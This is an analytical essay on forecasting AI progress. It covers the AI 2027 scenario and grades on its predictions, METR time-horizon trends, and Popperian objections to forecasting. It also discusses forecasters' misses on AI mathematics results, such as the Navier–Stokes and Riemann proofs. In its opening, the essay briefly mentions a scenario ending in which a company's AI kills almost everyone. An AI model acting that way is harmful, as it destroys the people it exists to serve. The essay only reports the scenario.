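The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In 2025 AI agents can do tasks such as ordering a burrito, but they often make mistakes. By early 2026 OpenBrain's AI codes well enough that the company improves its algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI. During 2027 the AI takes over programming and then research, and by the end of the year it is far better than people at nearly everything. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races against China, and the company's AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

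Both endings depend on a feedback loop. Researchers improve AI by thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, and running the tests on expensive computers. If AI does the thinking and the coding, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on its successor. But a shortage of computers limits the gain, so in the scenario, 200,000 copies of an AI that outperforms the best human programmers make algorithms improve only about four times as fast.

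METR's study of Anthropic found a similar gap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company was improving its AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier. People probably exaggerate their own productivity, but even a real twelvefold gain for each employee can speed up overall progress by much less when experiments have to wait for computers.

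### Task length as a yardstick

The forecasters based their dates partly on METR's time horizons. METR timed people on software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people, not the model, need for tasks that the model solves with 50 percent probability.

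Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. It will succeed on 67 percent of six-hour tasks and 80 percent of three-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is only three hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last increase is two doublings in six months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Even if GPT-5's figure were exact, the doubling time over those six months could have been from about six weeks to eight months.

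The trend is steadier over longer periods. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double.

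Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI, so a model can get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that a computer can score all of them and that mistakes are penalized in few.

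Kokotajlo and his colleagues also expected each doubling to take less time than the one before. If a model starts with a horizon of one hour and the first doubling takes four months, the second doubling, from two hours to four, would take less than four months.

| Time horizon | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4 months | Months if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
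| About 1 working year | 11 | 44 | 27 |
| About 500 working years | 20 | 80 | 35 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 40 |

The last figure is 4/(1 − 0.9), the sum of the infinite series 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … An AI that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the idea isn't absurd. But the date depends heavily on that 10 percent.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) counted this among the method's "huge weaknesses." Another is that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

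### Grading the first year

The scenario mixes rate, arrival and content forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the early forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

| Claim in the scenario | Kind of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | Rate | About $20 billion |
| The best score on a programming test rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | Rate | 74.5% |
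| Agents make substantial code changes on their own in 2025 | Arrival | Happened, in the authors' judgment |
| AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027 | Arrival | Not yet known |
| In 2027, AI reasons in internal signals instead of words | Content | Not yet known |

For the measurable claims, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real events relative to the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Combining the categories gave between 58 and 66 percent of the predicted pace, which they rounded to 65. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75 percent.

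These grades depend on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75 percent in February. The August update put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the forecasters had by then stopped counting some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The programming score in the table was one of their worst misses, so dropping it may have raised the figure.

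The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent comes mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centers. On the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, progress was 17 percent of what had been predicted. A reply on the same page points out that the leading companies' revenue has since overtaken the prediction, which suggests that customers find AI useful beyond its benchmark scores.

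Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with OpenAI's data on its own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that its AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario implies. Naam nevertheless thinks forecasters of this kind have often been "stunningly accurate."

Lifland doesn't expect the whole story to come true, and neither should anyone else. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he describes a trade-off between being plausible and being specific. If a story has 20 independent details and each is 80 percent likely, about 16 of them should come true, but the chance that all 20 will is about 1 percent. It is therefore fair to grade the claims separately, but a good score on revenue then gives very little support to the story's ending.

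### Dates that moved out and back

A pace multiplier also gives new dates for the scenario's events. The scenario takes 21 months to reach the start of the takeoff at the beginning of 2027. At 65 percent of that speed, the same events would take 32 months, which moves the start of the takeoff to the end of 2027. This calculation assumes a constant multiplier, even though the scenario describes accelerating progress.

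The group also forecasts dates with a separate model and has revised them several times. The two main milestones are an automated coder, which a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI. The December 2025 figures in the table come from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色), a Japanese trade press article, and the latest figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

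| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, though the authors' medians were later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher before 2029, with 50% probability (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

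The August forecast relied largely on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. But his lower bound for the uplift was 1.04, and starting from there would delay the automated coder until 2030.

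He was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave almost the same date. The methods used different data, but the same person had chosen the settings for all three. The forecasters admit in the update that they might have been biased toward their existing views.

Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. So the measure that had lagged furthest behind in February was now ahead, at least at one company and based on METR's partly secret evidence.

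Forecasts should change with new evidence, and the group moved its dates both earlier and later. But the dates moved by several years in under a year, mostly because of how fast AI was improving, so the latest ones will probably move again.

### Prophecy with statistics

一色 writes that the original scenario felt rather like fortune-telling. Brett Hall, who debated Masrani about Popper's proof, makes a more serious version of this complaint in a series of videos. He and other followers of Deutsch argue that progress in AI consists of new ideas, which nobody can derive from existing data. They therefore consider any forecast of such progress a prophecy, however statistical it looks. They don't think it helps to admit that the date might be wrong, because that still assumes superhuman AI is coming.

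The objection works well against the scenario's technical details. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers make two breakthroughs in March 2027. They let AI reason in internal signals that carry more information than words, and they train it on the results of its own slow, careful work. Researchers had already published versions of both ideas before April 2025. MacIntyre's argument implies this, since the forecasters could describe only ideas that somebody had already had. They would have missed any 2027 breakthrough that nobody had thought of when they wrote.

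Users of GPT-3 noticed in 2020 that it did better when it worked step by step, writing out its reasoning before answering. In his earlier scenario, from August 2021, Kokotajlo correctly forecast that this trick, now called "chain of thought," would become important. He did so more than a year before ChatGPT came out, which is impressive, but the scenario is only an apparent counterexample because the trick was already known.

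Like Popper's proof, Hall's objection is much weaker against arrival and rate forecasts. AI 2027 also predicted the leading AI company's revenue nearly correctly and the overall pace of progress to within about a third, which would be odd if nobody could predict anything about the growth of knowledge. This is real evidence, but it comes mostly from 2025 and early 2026, when people still did nearly all the research, so it is weak evidence about a time when AI does most of it.

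Hall also applies Deutsch's rule more strictly than Deutsch does. When Walker asked about immortality, Deutsch said that "I expect this to happen" is acceptable if it only describes a personal conjecture. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their scenario a best guess, and they explain what would cause the events in it. But in November the group used its dates to argue for an urgent pause in AI development, and a personal conjecture is weak grounds for that unless the explanation behind it is good. The argument should therefore be about the feedback loop, and calling the forecast a prophecy doesn't settle whether the loop exists.

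### The critics' forecasts

Followers of Deutsch and Hall also make forecasts. They expect that larger language models will never become creative minds without a philosophical breakthrough, that AI will help people solve problems rather than replace them, and that it won't cause lasting unemployment. They also expect a real AGI to be a moral person who cooperates with humans.

These claims depend on future knowledge just as much as AI 2027 does. Whether AI causes lasting unemployment depends on what it learns to do, what new work people invent, and what governments decide. If nobody can foresee these things, nobody can rule out mass unemployment, and a consistent follower of Popper would have to say that we don't know whether it will happen.

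The claim about creative minds is the most defensible because it comes with a theory. Deutsch thinks that people are "universal explainers" who create explanations that weren't in any data, while language models only recombine what people have written. If that is right, more data and computing won't produce a mind. But he also says that nobody understands how people create explanations. Without that understanding, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a given program lacks the ability, or that training will never produce it, since evolution produced it in people without anyone understanding how.

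METR's latest tests give the critics some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI has been proving famous theorems, which is hard to describe as recombining what people have written. Poor judgment in 2026 is a reason to doubt a forecast for 2027, but it can't show that AI will never judge well.

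### Theories of history and missing frequencies

People can doubt the scenario without accepting Popper. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about the future of AI are mostly disagreeing about history. "Transformationalists" think technology tends to accelerate, and "skeptics" think growth usually runs into limits. Kurzweil and his long-time critic Theodore Modis agree that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves, and differ mainly over when the curves will flatten. Fisher and Severini say no scientific proof can settle such questions.

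The skeptics' curves can be wrong too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. In the United States, internet use has reached about 92 percent and is still rising.

Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts for 2100, but they seem less right about the next year or two, where measurements change people's minds, as METR's report did. Epoch AI tests competing curves by how well each predicts data it hasn't seen, which could at least settle a short-range disagreement about acceleration.

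They also notice that a belief in transformative AI encourages companies to race for it and so may help bring it about, which is an example of what Popper called the Oedipus effect. A forecast could also prevent what it predicts by frightening governments into a pause. The AI 2027 group deals with this by forecasting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down. That makes the forecast conditional, as Popper wanted, but it can't be tested if governments do step in.

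The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in 2024 to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Like Deutsch, they accept odds that come from a tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. They also accept odds that come from past cases, as with car insurance. Nobody has either for extinction by AI, so the estimates are just people's judgments, and a forecaster's good record on elections doesn't show that these judgments mean anything.

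This applies less strongly to dates than to extinction, because forecasters can test themselves on AI questions that resolve within months. The results so far are mixed. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on the programming test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated the AI companies' revenue by half. The August model put the probability of another event below 4 percent, and that event seems to have happened by November. One miss doesn't prove the model was badly calibrated, but nobody has a long run of similar forecasts to compare it with.

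Lifland answers that people can't avoid the question. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. That person has to assume something about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work. This is true, but choosing a cheaper course or one that leads to several careers would make the exact date matter less.

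### Vinge's opaque wall

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought forecasting would get harder once AI improves itself. In 1983, according to Fisher and Severini, he argued that people could be surer of a coming "singularity" than of the technical steps leading to it, which nobody could yet predict. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a passage he wrote ten years later, in which he said science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future." Vinge was confident that the singularity would arrive but thought it hopeless to forecast what would come after it. Popper would have agreed that nobody could forecast what comes after, but for him the obstacle is new knowledge, whether humans or AI have it.

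Yampolskiy gives a short proof of Vinge's point. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligent AI, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof shows at most that nobody can predict all of the AI's decisions. People can still predict that it will win at chess, or that it won't send a message faster than light. Yampolskiy cites Michael Nielsen's similar reply to Vinge, that the laws of physics would still rule some things out.

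The speed of progress does get harder to predict. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. A simple model shows why small errors matter. Let P be the progress made so far, measured in years of work at the old pace, and suppose that AI raises the pace in proportion to P:

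pace = 1 + kP

After t years, P = (e^(kt) − 1)/k.

| Strength of feedback (k) | Progress after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 32 |

After one year the three cases are hard to tell apart, but after five years one has produced twice as much progress as another. A forecaster who has measured the feedback for only a year can therefore say very little about what AI will be like in five years.

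Arrival dates vary less, as they did with Cotra's anchors. Suppose one forecaster thinks superhuman AI needs 10 more years of progress at the old pace, and another thinks 30. With k at 0.5, the first amount takes 3.6 years and the second 5.5, so a 20-year disagreement shrinks to about two years. But this happens only if the feedback lasts. If it stops after the first year and research returns to its old pace, they will be 20 years apart again.

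## What forecasters expected of AI in mathematics, and what happened

AI has begun to produce new knowledge in mathematics, and well over a thousand people had forecast when it would. This makes it possible to start scoring their forecasts, which nobody can yet do for the dates that the AI 2027 group gave for superhuman AI researchers. Mathematics also suits this kind of test because people can state a theorem long before anyone proves it, and a computer can check the proof.

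### What people expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on long-range risks. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), 169 people took part over four months. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert expected the medal in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

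In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected such quick progress. The experts had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3 percent.

Solving a Millennium Prize problem was a much harder target. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved only one. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this rank in about 2054. The writer Benjamin Todd reports this result in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

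That date is seven years later than one from the previous year's survey, in which researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. Solving a famous mathematical problem is one of those tasks, so it can't come later than all of them. The two groups were not identical, but the discrepancy suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about either date.

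The Institute later set up LEAP, a standing panel of 339 experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20 percent.

Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Others ignored his statement or dismissed it as company publicity. His statement was a good clue, since AI settled that problem 20 months later, though at a different company.

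The exact wording of a question also matters. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and the median answer from 17 people was December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. An AI that gave a mathematician crucial help would therefore count under LEAP's question but not under Metaculus'.

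### What happened

FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, consists of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's model o3 raised the top score from 2 percent to 24 percent in December 2024. The top score was about 41 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Only 23 percent of the LEAP experts had expected AI to solve the test by 2030.

FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a high score did not prove that AI could do research. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians began a test called First Proof, using ten problems they had solved but not published. One of them, Lauren Williams, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was not very good at creative leaps far from problems people had already solved. Another, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, told a worried student that mathematics was "quite 'safe,'"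 according to The Indian Express's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He had not seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems in a later round.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The question is whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a shrinking vortex that does so. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The official rules list four statements to prove, and the agents proved the two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Some mathematicians cared more about a fluid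 with no such force. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a solution for that case, also found with AI, according to Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved. That is roughly 230 problems, or 6 percent of those tried. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

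One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Nobody had proved any fixed limit below 1 for the real parts of these zeros until OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8. This allows an error of very roughly 10¹⁴ in the estimated count of primes up to 10¹⁶, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10⁸.

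On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The communities had run several independent checkers and confirmed that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis.

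Counting solved problems is a crude way to measure progress, and in August *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) still described the speed-up in mathematics as likely but hard to benchmark. Its size has since become clearer. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That rate is at least 68 times the earlier average, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

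### Who came closest

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress, up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though just slightly. Todd thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take between six and 18 months would have done pretty well.

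| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
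| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large so far (most forecasters) | Nothing large so far |

Todd's two forecasts of test scores were more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel's, and both were still far too low.

Company leaders have a reason to exaggerate, but they also see results before anyone else, as the DeepMind remark illustrates. Their first place in Todd's ranking is still weak evidence of skill. A person who always expects fast progress will look like a skilled forecaster over any 18 months in which progress is fast, much as Julian Simon did in the 1980s.

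Forecasters did much better on jobs and GDP. These were easier to forecast because a country's output rarely changes much in a year and a half, so a forecast of little change is usually close. New knowledge also takes time to affect the economy. A theorem counts as soon as somebody proves it, but companies have to buy an AI system, learn to use it and reorganize their work before it affects GDP. So these forecasts, like a forecast of the number of 40-year-olds in 2060, depended less on unknown discoveries. Their success is little evidence that forecasts of employment in 2035 will be accurate.

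Some forecasters also predicted AI's progress in mathematics well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent. The actual score was 40.7 percent. The same group was 20 points too low on a test of hacking, but its forecasts were not generally off by decades.

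### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes one of his mistakes to not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Since no score can pass 100 percent, this idea works better when applied to the odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Suppose a score has just risen from 2 to 4 percent in six months. One forecaster predicts that the score will rise two points every six months, and another predicts that the odds will double every six months.

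| Months since the start | Adding 2 points | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 6% | 8% |
| 24 | 10% | 25% |
| 36 | 14% | 57% |
| 48 | 18% | 84% |

Both methods fit the data so far, and their forecasts are still nearly the same after a year. After four years, one forecaster expects AI to fail most of the test, while the other expects it to pass most of it. The doubling method makes sense if a model's ability improves steadily and many of the problems are moderately difficult, because the model then starts solving many of them at about the same time.

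Using the right scale would not have been enough to forecast the pace, because the 2025 trend depended on the starting point. The odds on FrontierMath doubled five times that year measured from the 2 percent before o3, but only once measured from o3's 24 percent. Someone extending the trend at the end of 2025 could have justified almost any pace in between. From then to September 2026, the odds doubled about four and a half times.

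Todd's other mistake was to expect progress to slow down again. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. For example, METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can do, grows 8-fold in 21 months if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every three and a half months. A forecast halfway between them, at four and a half doublings, gives about 23-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of nearly three if the faster trend continues.

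It was reasonable to forecast a rate of progress between the older trend and the recent, faster one. Solar panel prices fell unusually fast between 2008 and 2013, then went back to falling at the older, slower rate. The data available in early 2025 did not rule out a similar slowdown in AI.

Todd also thought AI might have much more trouble with open problems than with hard problems that have known answers. He gave a Millennium-level result a 7 percent chance by December 2027. Many mathematicians reasonably made the same distinction after the Olympiad, but the Navier–Stokes result came just 14 months after the gold medals.

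Nearly all of these forecasts missed in the same direction, though they came from several groups over three years and used different methods. Bad luck doesn't explain this very well, but it is possible. The forecasts all depended on how fast AI would improve, so one surprise could have made nearly all of them wrong together. A median of 2054 also leaves plenty of room for an earlier date, and an expert who said 20 percent by 2030 may have been well calibrated.

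### Predicting a proof without knowing it

Some people foresaw that AI would transform mathematics, and they did not need to know any of the proofs to do so. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would completely revolutionize pure mathematical research within the next century, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In late 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve a few high-profile ones. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had made a similar forecast that July, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy."

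MacIntyre's argument about the wheel applies to predicting the content of a proof, not to arrival forecasts like these. Nobody who forecast a solution of the Riemann hypothesis described how the proof would work.

Predicting when a particular theorem would be proved was much harder. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and a week before Alpöge released one, they expected it in 2035. Many of them don't update their answers often, so their real expectations may have been somewhat earlier. thezvi also quotes Tao as saying, 35 days before the proof, that it would need something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 percent and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It later recognized that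 somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

Someone who knows part of a proof can better predict when it will be finished. In August, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and instead improved a known result about the zeros. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. That may well have been correct, since the proof in November followed a different route. Alpöge's timeline for that route starts with an announcement by OpenAI on October 6. Before then, even an expert would have had little reason to predict a proof in November, though a few weeks later Alpöge had an excellent reason that hardly anyone else knew about.

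Some successful dates were probably luck. On July 20, a writer called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on November 21, 2026, the same day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the actual proof. In the story, the proof fits in a tweet, and by February somebody has overturned Gödel's theorem. Many people post stories about the future, and nobody collects the ones with the wrong date.

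Matt Schwartz also won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt, having bet at even odds in December 2024 that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz was acting as if the chance were at least 50 percent. Nearly every estimate available at the time was lower, so Litt had made a good bet.

After the proof, forecasters quickly raised their estimates for P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. On prediction markets, the probability that it would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week. thezvi thinks 5 percent was too low but calls the rise an overreaction. One dramatic success is a poor basis for a tenfold increase, since P versus NP may be much harder for AI than the Riemann hypothesis was.

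### Whether AI only recombines what is known

Followers of Deutsch say that language models only recombine what people have written, and some of the new proofs do look like that. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart." Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the Riemann zeros describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

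The Riemann proof also built on earlier human work. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement for a simpler mathematical setting that mirrors the whole numbers, using a kind of calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced this calculus with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude also supplied parts of the argument in which Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

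If "recombining" means using existing pieces, the claim is true, but it is also true of people. Sauer begins by saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Einstein built general relativity with geometry that Riemann and others had worked out decades earlier. The theory was new because nobody had put those pieces together to explain gravity. Sauer calls OpenAI's use of his own trick "deeply creative."

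If the claim means that AI cannot produce knowledge that nobody had before, the results of 2026 refute it. Nobody knew in 2025 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and nobody could have found out by searching a library. AI also did more than look for counterexamples to other people's conjectures, which would be closer to brute-force search. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter for people over the previous decade.

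A follower of Deutsch can still reply that a proof is not an explanation, since a computer can verify 17 million lines without anyone learning why the theorem is true. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that solving famous problems is only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters in mathematics.

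People also chose nearly all the problems. In Popper's scheme, AI now supplies many of the tentative theories in mathematics and Lean eliminates the errors, but both the starting problems and the new ones that follow still come mostly from people. Mathematics is a small world in Jaeger's sense, and most sciences have nothing like Lean.

This reply is much better than the original claim, but it is narrower, and some evidence already counts against it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. The Decoder reports that a week later, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. That would have been hard to do without learning something from the proof about why it worked. In August, Claude found a result about the Riemann zeros that nobody had asked for. It had failed at the problem it was given, made progress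 on a related one, and offered to write a paper about it.

Mathematicians already knew the neighboring problem, so this was only a small step toward choosing problems. A harder test would be whether AI can pose a question or define a concept that nobody asked for and mathematicians then explore for years, as they did with Riemann's.
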